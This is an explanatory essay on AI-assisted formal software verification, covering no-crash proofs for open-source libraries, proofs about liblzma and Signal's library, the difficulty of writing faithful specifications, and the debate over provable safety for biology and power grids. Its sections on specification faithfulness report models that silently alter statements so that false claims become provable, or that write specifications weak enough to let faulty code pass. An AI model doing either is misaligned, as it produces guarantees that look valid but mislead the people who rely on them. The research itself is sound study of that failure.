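On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published a study of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

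Fuzzing a library requires an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some part of the library. For a library that reads XML files, the entry point hands the bytes to the XML reader, and the fuzzer watches for a crash. The study used 239 of these entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for the formal verification of existing software with AI") describe the method:

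1. The researchers compiled each entry point, together with its library, into a program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a simple instruction set.
2. They converted the expected outcome of the fuzz test into a theorem. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof against the theorem.

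The number of inputs that each theorem covers has about 150 million digits.

This method avoids much of the work of writing specifications, because programmers had already written the tests. It also removes the need to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about the machine code. If the compiler introduced a memory error, no valid proof could exist. The method also doesn't require anyone to rewrite an old C library in a language designed for verification.

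The proofs came to about 180 million lines. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Anthropic says the work took a few weeks, and its post lists 15 contributors. If all 15 had worked on nothing else for a month, each entry point would have taken less than two working days of human effort, excluding any time they had already spent on tools. By comparison, verifying seL4 took about half a working day per line of C.

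### Bugs found along the way

Fuzzers had already tested these libraries, in some cases for years. OpenNET reports that Claude still found hundreds of bugs while trying to prove the libraries safe, and wrote fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control.

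When Claude patched a library, the proof applied to the patched version, not to the one people already run.

The material Anthropic is publishing includes proofs for programs that needed no changes and specifications for programs Claude could not prove correct. EconoTimes does not list proofs for the patched libraries as part of it. Without those proofs, outsiders can check only part of the result. Other teams can use better models to attempt the proofs Claude could not complete.

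### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

A program that misread every file or accepted a forged password would still satisfy a basic no-crash theorem if it never crashed. Some of the study's theorems are stronger, because programmers often put assertions in their tests. An assertion is a condition that must hold when the program reaches it, for example that decoding an encoded message returns the original. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists such round trips among the properties the study covered, along with algebraic laws and agreement with a reference version.

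Even the weaker theorems rule out many vulnerabilities. Memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to the cyber resilience essay, so a proof that software has none eliminates the largest class.

The proofs also depend on a simplified computer:

- **One thread.** The program does one thing at a time. Many servers run several threads at once, and some of their worst bugs appear only when two threads touch the same data in an unlucky order.
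- **Static linking.** Each program contains all the library code it needs in one file. Programs on most computers load shared libraries when they start, so the code that runs may differ from the code in the proof.
- **Modeled surroundings.** The proofs assume a particular description of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor that works as documented.
- **Chosen entry points.** If no entry point reaches a function, the theorem does not cover that function.

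### Why the estimate for full correctness still stands

Verifying 123 libraries in a few weeks doesn't refute the estimate that one 100,000-line program would take 200 person-years, because the estimate is for functional correctness, where a longer program needs a longer specification. The study's main theorems are statements like "this program never crashes", which is about as long for a program of a million lines as for one of a thousand. The third finding behind the formula therefore doesn't hold for these theorems, and without it the square in the formula does not follow.

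The study also consisted of many separate proofs. Under the formula, ten unrelated programs of 10,000 lines need ten times as much proof as one, but a single program of 100,000 lines needs a hundred times as much because its parts affect one another. Verifying more small libraries is therefore little help in estimating how much proof a browser would need.

The study does cast doubt on the expected speed-up of 3 to 10 times, which now looks much too low for no-crash theorems about small programs. But the essay made an exception for a major effort to speed up verification, and a leading AI company working with a specialist firm arguably counts as one.

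Anthropic and Theorem also proved some results much closer to functional correctness. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib algorithm matches RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. This was existing code, unlike the AI-written zlib in Lean, which was a new program.

In another experiment, AI wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, which OpenNET reports were all known edge cases. The test was useful even with the proof, because CPython has no complete formal definition, and a proof can only compare the new interpreter with somebody's description of CPython.

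### One decoder in seventy days

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved 22 theorems about the decompression code in liblzma. This compression library is part of xz-utils, a package that many Linux systems use. Each theorem states that one function makes no invalid use of memory and that, if the function finishes, its result matches a mathematical model of what it should do.

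The work took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. One function of 338 lines needed 183,268 lines of proof, or about 540 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the 338 lines use abbreviations that expand to 1,934 lines of C, and because there is little need for AI-written proofs to be short.

At this length, even checking a proof is difficult. One file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory to check. The agents' tools therefore extracted individual goals from a large proof so that separate agents could work on them in parallel. The statement of a single goal could exceed 100,000 lines. A June 2026 talk from Lean (2026) described the related problem that tools for turning code and specifications into statements to prove had not yet scaled up inside proof assistants.

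People had less to do in the liblzma project than in earlier ones. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as its project manager. In the liblzma project, another AI agent did the scheduling. When an agent found that a goal could not be proved as stated, it proposed a correction to the specification, and a person decided whether to accept it.

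The agents also found a minor flaw. In one unusual case, the library does arithmetic on null pointers, which the C standard does not define.

The theorems do not show that the functions ever finish. When a function calls others, its theorem assumes that they behave as described, and the team did not prove that all these descriptions fit together. The team also did not verify the code that reads the .xz file format or the code that compresses data. They had to rewrite the largest function slightly because their tools could not handle its original structure.

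Memory safety would not have stopped the best-known attack on xz-utils either. In 2024, somebody planted a backdoor in the library by tampering with its build and release process.

The proofs for part of one library took seventy days, while those for 239 entry points took a few weeks. This suggests that stronger properties take much more work to prove, but the comparison is rough because the two teams had different tools and resources, and one worked on C source code while the other worked on machine code. Shlyakhtun and colleagues first considered SQLite, which the cyber resilience essay suggests as a target, but rejected it and several other programs as too large or too reliant on features their tools did not support.

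### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious result so far about security itself. It verifies key security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal app's encryption protocol. Earlier researchers had proved properties of the protocol on paper or in simplified models. The new proofs connect those properties to libsignal's unmodified 64-bit ARM machine code.

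The proofs cover forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. They also cover post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes secure again some time after keys are stolen. Finally, they cover authentication and the secrecy of the opening handshake, in which two phones agree on their first keys.

A proof that a program never crashes would not rule out any of these failures. A messaging program could send every key to an attacker without making a memory error.

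In this system, one kind of agent writes specifications in Lean with human guidance, and a team of others searches for proofs without supervision. The provers wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that these proofs depend on, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

A smaller project shows that such work does not require a company of Google's size. *libshrincs* (2026) is a C library for a signature scheme that its designers propose for Bitcoin to resist quantum attacks. Language models wrote most of its proofs under human guidance, and the proofs cover one component of the scheme, a one-time signature. One proof shows that this component is secure under stated assumptions, and another shows that the C code implements it correctly. The developer wrote a tutorial so that people who don't know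 Rocq can review the definitions.

### From RISC-V to the processors people use

Most people run the libraries in Anthropic's study on x86 or ARM processors, and x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the example of a standard function that compares two pieces of text. The version in the simple C library that the study used has 14 instructions and four jumps when compiled for RISC-V. The version that glibc, the usual C library on Linux, selects for the x86 processor Leip's team used has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

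Leip's team at the security companies Zellic and V12 began work in mid-September 2026. By October 30 they had published a Lean proof covering a complete x86 program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. They believe it is the first such proof for a program built with glibc.

The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash during start-up but limits what it may do before then. It also assumes one particular model of processor. Because glibc selects different code for different processors, the theorem might not cover the same program on another machine.

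The program is still single-threaded and statically linked, as in Anthropic's study. The result removes one of that study's limits, the processor, but for a much smaller set of programs. Leip expects that the processor needs to be modeled only once, in which case later x86 proofs should take less work than the first.

### Which software is now within reach

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) observes that people used to ask how to prove a property and now ask what they still cannot prove. Fonseca's survey of the autumn's announcements gives examples of what has been proved. The AI company Harmonic used its prover to fix bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and to prove that a faster version gives the same results. Another company, Theorem, proved that a sandbox built on xv6, a small teaching kernel, keeps the programs inside it isolated.

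| Kind of software | What AI has helped to prove | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries that read or decompress files | No crashes on inputs under 64 MB, for entry points in 123 libraries | Dynamic linking, and x86 or ARM at the same scale |
| Cryptographic code | Secrecy and authentication in Signal's library | The same for most other protocols in use |
| Arithmetic libraries | A faster version gives the same results as the original | Little, for small libraries |
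| Sandboxes and small kernels | Isolation on a teaching kernel | Kernels with many features and several processor cores |
| Servers, browsers and full operating systems | Selected components | Nearly everything else |

The first two rows matter most to defenders, because attackers often get in by sending a file or a message that a program has to read. The programs in those rows are also small and have clear tasks, which helps because specification and modeling have become the bottleneck, as Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026).

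If the quadratic estimate is even roughly right, Chrome, in the last row, is still too large to prove correct, at about 50 million lines. A more realistic target is the part of a large system that keeps attackers contained. Firecracker, which separates customers' programs from one another in Amazon's cloud, has about 50,000 lines. By the formula, proving it fully correct would take 50 person-years with a tenfold speed-up and five with a hundredfold speed-up.

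Fonseca thinks AI companies currently sell computing below cost, which makes this a good time to attempt proofs about machine code. If prices rise, teams may return to cheaper methods that prove less.

Some old software also can't be verified yet, because nobody has fully defined in mathematical terms what its instructions mean. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and each vendor's version works slightly differently. Researchers tried to write such a definition for COBOL in the 1990s and covered about 40% of the language. AI could translate COBOL programs into a newer language, but proving that the translation behaves like the original would require the same definition.

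## Writing the specifications and models that proofs depend on

Proofs that are easy to produce don't help until somebody has stated precisely what to prove. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* illustrates this with two alien invasions. In the first, the aliens will spare humanity if it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year. That would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it because they have already verified a smaller compiler. In the second, the aliens demand a verified web browser, and humanity would fail because nobody can define what a browser should do.

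### A sorting routine that loses its input

Suppose a company asks an AI for a routine that sorts numbers from smallest to largest, with a proof that it works. Somebody writes the specification "no item in the output is larger than the item after it". This doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, so a routine that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof checker will accept a very short proof that it does.

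Fixing this is harder than it looks. Each row below adds a requirement to those above it and gives an output that still meets all of them for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Added requirement | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output item occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every input item occurs in the output | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each item occurs equally often in both | 1, 3, 3 (correct) |

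The last requirement makes the previous three unnecessary, so the correct specification is shorter than some of the wrong ones. This specification still does not limit the routine's running time, which matters if an attacker can choose a list that makes it run for hours.

Experts, too, can mistake a weak specification for a strong one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to be in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

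Some errors in a specification show up when the proof fails. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum. If an AI omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, the theorem is false and has no proof. But a specification that requires too little of the output, or assumes too much about the input, makes the proof easier, so better provers will not expose those errors.

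### Intent, models and reality

Preparing for a proof involves three jobs:

- **Stating intent:** deciding what the program must and must not do, and writing it formally.
- **Modeling the language or machine:** defining mathematically what each instruction does, so that a proof can connect the program's text to its behavior.
- **Checking the match:** finding out whether the specification reflects what people want and whether the model behaves like the real system.

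Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Engineers have to decide whether to rule out memory errors or to guarantee that items leave in the order they arrived. They also have to decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations cannot be interrupted. One good model of C could serve every C program, but engineers would still have to specify what each program is meant to do.

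Even a short request can be ambiguous. In Lahiri's example, a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one 2, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove both, giving 1, 3, 4. Lahiri calls translating such requests into checkable specifications "intent formalization". The main difficulty is that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

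Software can make better use of the user's time. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, writes several versions of a program, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user pick the correct one. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, which are much simpler than most real software.

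### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Verus is a tool for verifying programs written in the Rust language. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI models write specifications and proofs for 762 programming tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results, but only 42% of those passed three further checks: the specification had to be non-trivial, give the correct result on test cases, and be equivalent to a reference specification.

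Some of the failures may be false alarms, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ. About 24% of the accepted results had firmer evidence against them, usually a test case they got wrong. The models were well behind today's best. But the researchers also reviewed 61 reference specifications that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36.

Newer models do better. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) tested models on writing specifications for 581 programming contest problems. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a faithful specification for 78% of them, and other frontier models did so for 51% to 58%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve with correct code.

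*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how well models translate university-level mathematics into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87% of the 227 statements, but AI judges accepted only 58% as faithful. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83% without any tools. The judge rejected 54 of these two models' translations that had compiled, but a closer review found real errors in only 4 of them.

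The real error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work. Textbook theorems are much more precise than most requests for software.

Training a model to produce provable statements can make it less faithful to the original text. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation systems on reasoning steps with deliberate mistakes. One step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a model trained for such translation, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. All four specialized systems often made such silent corrections. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did so far less often.

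Bugs in existing code can mislead an AI in a similar way. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong. For some faulty programs, the models wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the bug or that copied it, so the programs passed verification. More elaborate prompting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

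### Wrong specifications in verified libraries

Mature verified libraries have had few known specification errors. HACL*, an encryption library used in Firefox and Linux, has 245,000 lines of verified source code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that its developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. Bugs were more common in the small amount of unverified C code around the library.

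libcrux, a newer encryption library, had specification errors that went unnoticed for 18 months. One concerned ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. To decompress a 4-bit value x, a program computes 3,329 × x ÷ 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. It does this by adding half the divisor, which is 8, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, a number that belongs in the formula for compression. For x = 0, the results are:

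**correct: (0 + 8) ÷ 16 → 0**

**specification: (0 + 1,664) ÷ 16 → 104**

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes this error and a second one, in which the specification added numbers in two incompatible representations. In both cases the program was right and the specification was wrong. Nobody noticed because the build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. A real attempt at those proofs would have failed and exposed the mismatch, so AI that makes proofs easier to produce could help catch errors of this type.

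*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's firm was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, which develops libcrux, but anyone can check the arithmetic above.

### The missing definitions of C and the systems around it

A proof about a C program needs a definition of what C programs do. In August 2026, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argued in *Escaping the Quicksand* that usable definitions of this kind are missing for much of the software everyone relies on, or exist only as separate pieces that do not fit together.

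One of their examples involves pointers, which hold memory addresses. Suppose two arrays are next to each other in memory, so the address just past the end of the first is also the address where the second begins. May a program use a pointer to the first array to access the second? One stage of GCC assumes that it matters which array a pointer came from, while a later stage treats pointers as plain numbers. These assumptions allow different optimizations and are incompatible, so no single definition of C can match both stages.

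There are similar gaps for LLVM IR, the intermediate language that many compilers use, and for the services that operating systems offer to programs. Concurrency, where several threads share memory, is even harder to specify. According to Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, no fast high-level language has a satisfactory definition of what may happen when threads access the same data without strict coordination.

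These gaps make it hard to prove that a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, securely confines an untrusted AI. If the hypervisor were written in Rust, engineers would need compatible definitions of Rust, LLVM IR, the linking of program files and the processor's memory protection. Researchers have defined several of these, but each definition took a large group many years, and combining them is still a research problem.

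Translation tools can introduce their own gaps. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate Rust code into a language for proofs, and *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of mismatch between the original code and the version that people verify.

The Anthropic and Theorem study avoided defining C by proving theorems about machine code, but it still relied on models of the processor and Linux. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want a coordinated effort to build the missing definitions, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They blame incentives for the delay, because no single company controls C or would get most of the benefit from defining it.

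### Specifications that also run as tests

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend that developers write specifications that a computer can run as tests, without waiting for all this. Such a specification computes whether something the program did was allowed. For the sorting routine, the test would check that the output is in order and that each item occurs as often as it does in the input. Developers can write the test in the language they already use and run it on millions of random lists. If they later want more certainty, they can try to prove that the check always passes.

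When a test and the specification disagree, the mistake may be in the specification. Developers can also check whether the specification rejects deliberately wrong outputs. The first draft of the sorting specification would have accepted an empty list as the output for 3, 1, 3, and its author would have seen the problem immediately.

But test cases miss some errors in specifications. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications that matched their references, and the test cases detected 82% of the changes. Of the AI-written specifications that passed every available test, Verus could prove only 63% equivalent to the reference.

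### When AI does the whole job

The engineer who leads Anthropic's coding agent reported that Claude Opus 5.5, after a couple of short prompts, had formalized a software package and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. In their September 2026 assessment, Tolmach and Klaus call this good news because formalization forces a person or an AI to reason explicitly about behavior and assumptions. But they say such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct. If an AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the model and specification, the theorem may not apply to the actual code.

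In one example, researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that keeps servers in agreement using a published algorithm called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across frontier models, specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real code.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer to produce models with a mechanical translator, because engineers can fix a mistake in one of its rules for every program at once. They also suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Their company sells this kind of expertise, but the etcd example supports their concern.

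### How soon this step could get cheaper

AI may soon write and vet specifications as well as proofs. The judge accepted 21% of textbook statements from GPT-5.2 and 83% from GPT-6 Astra when both models had the same prompt and no tools. Runnable specifications also provide the kind of automatic feedback that helped AI improve at proofs. Agarwal and colleagues compiled specifications into ordinary code and tested them on contest data, including inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. A company could use the same test as a reward in training.

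Making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to write good specifications. Programmers sometimes distort a specification to resemble the code, because otherwise the verifier cannot check that the code meets it. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the specification adds up a list from one end and the program adds it up from the other, and Dafny cannot prove without help that the totals are equal. Wang and colleagues advise people to write the simplest specification they can review and let AI prove that the program meets it.

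Skeptics can reply that automatic feedback exists only where somebody has already worked out the right answers. Contest organizers supply test cases, but the owner of an old billing system may not know how it should handle unusual situations. AI judges can be used instead of tests, but Agarwal and colleagues found that one missed 26% of the failures their tests caught.

Judges also become less useful as models improve. Suppose 10 of 1,000 translations are wrong, and a judge makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. It rejects 9 of the wrong translations and 99 of the right ones, so only 8% of the translations it rejects are actually wrong. Feedback from the proof assistant can help agents write statements that compile but are unfaithful. When Zhang and colleagues let agents see Lean's error messages, the share of statements that compiled rose by 49 percentage points, but judges rejected nearly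 half of that gain as unfaithful.

Galois doubts that better AI can decide what a specification should require when people haven't: "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Its engineers spent several years trying to formalize PDF, which has a well-maintained written standard. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid, because PDF readers try to repair faulty documents and each does so slightly differently. The resulting specification matched neither what PDF readers actually do nor what people agree the software should do.

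These views are mostly about different tasks. AI is quickly getting better at translating clear requirements into formal specifications, and this step may soon stop being the bottleneck for encryption and network protocols, where programs follow detailed standards. One AI system that Lahiri describes turned written standards into verified parsers for 20 network formats. Deciding what a browser or billing system should do is slower, because AI can find the cases where people need to choose, but people still have to agree on the choices.

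### Properties that need little new specification

Defenders can start before people agree on every specification, because some useful properties are nearly the same for every program, and somebody has already written others down in another form.

| Property | What somebody must write for each program |
|---|---|
| No crashes or memory errors | Almost nothing, once there is a model of the language or processor |
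| Decompressing a file returns the original | One line |
| A new version behaves like the old one | Almost nothing, but the proof also preserves old bugs |
| The program follows a published standard | A formal version of the standard |
| A browser does what its users want | A definition on which nobody has agreed |

Rust's compiler already enforces a rule against memory errors in most Rust code, without asking programmers for a separate specification.

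A property can be easy to state but hard to model. Programmers can write encryption code whose running time does not depend on the secret key, but Bhargavan warns that a compiler may add steps that make the running time depend on it. A proof about the source code would not cover the compiled program.

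## Why guarantees come sooner for software than for biology and the physical world

Even a perfect specification needs an accurate model of the thing it describes. For a program, the model can be nearly exact because people wrote the rules that determine what it does. A processor's manual defines the effect of every instruction, and engineers build the chip to match. A simple program that starts from the same memory contents and receives the same inputs does the same thing every time. Engineers can read every bit of its state, copy it and compare it with the model millions of times.

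Biologists have to infer a living cell's rules from incomplete experiments because nobody wrote those rules down, and the rules they find in one cell may not hold in another. Biologists also cannot record everything inside a cell at one moment, and the cell changes while they work.

A city is harder still in one respect, because people react to whatever engineers put there. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, that record no longer predicts how safe the car will be.

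### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs would not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. The essay criticized Dalrymple and colleagues' framework and the earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro.

Dickson starts from the premise that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the risk. On that estimate, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

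The main example is a DNA synthesizer that can prove a sequence is harmless before making it. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus affects a person, researchers would have to simulate years of activity in the virus and the whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

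The simulation would also need a starting point. Google researchers who mapped one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would describe only one person's brain at one moment.

Dickson also warns that AI may help with proofs long before it helps with models of biology, and that the help with biology may come too late. Another problem Dickson raises is that someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

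### What Omohundro and Ammann replied

Omohundro replied that critics had misread the argument, which never claimed that formal methods could "magically find the rules" for any safety property people might want. Omohundro assumes a list of permitted DNA sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and asks only for a proof that the machine will make no others.

Checking designs against a permitted list is a much easier problem than the one the original paper described. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI would not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson's objection refutes the 2023 proposal but not the permitted list.

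Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. A commenter replied that a scientist who knew only those laws could not predict the details of how water freezes under pressure without seeing it happen. Others disagreed about what a computer with unlimited power could work out, but real computers are limited, so in practice people have to take measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that are "not deducible from physics alone".

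In the most detailed reply, Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme, argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows everything that can really happen and usually some things that cannot.

Researchers could apply Ammann's idea to viruses without simulating a body. A virus must enter a cell to infect it, so they would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus cannot infect people. Ten viral proteins and, say, 3,000 surface proteins would make 30,000 pairs to check. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts.

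This plan answers the claim that only a full simulation would work, but judging the pairs becomes the hard part. A model that judged each pair correctly 99.9% of the time would still make about 30 mistakes in 30,000 pairs. The surface proteins also vary from person to person, and some harmful sequences are not viruses. Ammann acknowledges that the plan is too hard for current technology.

Dickson's point about identifying the machine still partly holds. For software, a user can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed program with the one in the proof. Hardware has no such fingerprint, and Ammann agrees that people would need chips that resist tampering. ARIA still lists how to know that a proof belongs to a particular system as an open question.

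The prediction about AI has held up better for software than for biology. AI can now prove far more about software than it could in 2024, but none of those results provides a model of what a new virus does to a person. Ammann says the approach fits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic behavior does not dominate, which include power grids but exclude most of biology.

### A network protocol

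A network protocol, the rules by which computers exchange messages, is close to the ideal case. In 1978, Needham and Schroeder published one that lets two parties confirm each other's identity. In simplified form:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
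3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice, since nobody else could have read his number. But suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, who is dishonest. Mallory re-encrypts Alice's first message for Bob and forwards Bob's reply to Alice. Alice decrypts Bob's number and returns it to Mallory, who can now convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. If Bob had put his own name in the second message, Alice would have noticed that the message did not come from Mallory.

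This flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, until Lowe found it in 1995 with the help of an analysis tool, according to Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. In the usual model for such tools, an attacker can read, block, alter and send any message, but cannot break the encryption. Nobody has to predict what a real attacker will do on the network, because the model already allows all of it. For these network attacks, a sound overapproximation of the kind Ammann wants for biology can be stated in one sentence.

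The proof still has limits. Sherman and colleagues point out that this type of analysis misses mistakes in the code, weak encryption and the use of a protocol in an unsuitable setting.

### A power-grid controller

A controller for a power grid needs a model of the physical equipment as well as the software. Engineers can often prove such a system safe with a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

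Suppose that x is how far the grid's frequency is from its target, in hertz, and that equipment may fail if x goes beyond 0.5 in either direction. Each second the controller halves the deviation, while changes in supply and demand push it up or down by d, which is at most 0.1:

**next x = 0.5 × x + d**

A barrier certificate is a boundary that the system cannot cross. Here, a boundary at 0.2 works. If x is between −0.2 and 0.2, the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so x never leaves that range. This one calculation covers every possible sequence of disturbances for as long as the controller runs.

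A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its target. It is a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. Without disturbances, x² has these properties, because each step halves the deviation x and so leaves a quarter of x². The deviation therefore shrinks toward zero.

Real grids have too many variables for anyone to guess a certificate like this. ARIA is funding work on neural certificates, in which an AI trains a small neural network to replace x² or the boundary, and a separate checker confirms that the network has the required properties. As with proofs in Lean, nobody has to trust the AI that trained it.

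The calculation is only as good as the number 0.5. Suppose that many of the grid's batteries are offline, so the controller removes only a tenth of the deviation each second and the true multiplier is 0.9. If x starts at 0.2 and every disturbance is the worst possible, the deviation grows like this:

| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation (hertz) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

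The grid passes its limit after five seconds, although the proof contains no mistake.

An engineer who is unsure of the multiplier can prove a weaker result for a range of values. If the multiplier is anywhere from 0 to 0.8, a deviation that starts within 0.5 stays within 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. This is a small example of Ammann's approach. The guarantee is less precise, but it now holds even if some of the batteries are lost, though not as many as in the table.

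The system can also check its model while it runs. With any multiplier up to 0.8, a deviation of 0.2 can grow to at most 0.26 in one second. A reading of 0.28 therefore proves that the model is wrong, four seconds before the grid reaches its limit. A backup controller could then take over and disconnect some customers. This monitoring is useful because the guarantee holds only if the model is correct, though one critic of guaranteed safe AI objected that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

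Attackers make the bound on disturbances less reliable. Engineers might base the figure of 0.1 on years of ordinary operation, but someone who had hacked thousands of large appliances could exceed it by switching them all on at once. The grid's safety would then depend partly on the security of those appliances, which the grid's owner does not control.

### Recent proofs about physical systems

AI has begun to take over the proof work here too. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. They tried five problems:

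- braking a train that has air brakes
- cooling a nuclear power plant while limiting the discharge of coolant
- keeping a chemical reaction at a safe temperature
- keeping predators and prey above minimum numbers
- choosing safe starting conditions for an oscillator

The proof assistant's existing automation solved none of the five problems. GPT-5 solved two when it was given a full record of its failed attempts, and all five when it wrote itself a summary after each attempt. A problem counted as solved only if the system needed at most eight runs and $24 of model use. One human expert had spent three days on the cooling proof.

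The predator problem also shows how much a correct proof can leave out. A forest department may add animals at unpredictable intervals and must keep both species above a minimum forever. The standard equations for predators and prey have one pair of population sizes at which neither changes. In GPT-5's proof, the department adds just enough animals to reach that balance, and the populations then stay there.

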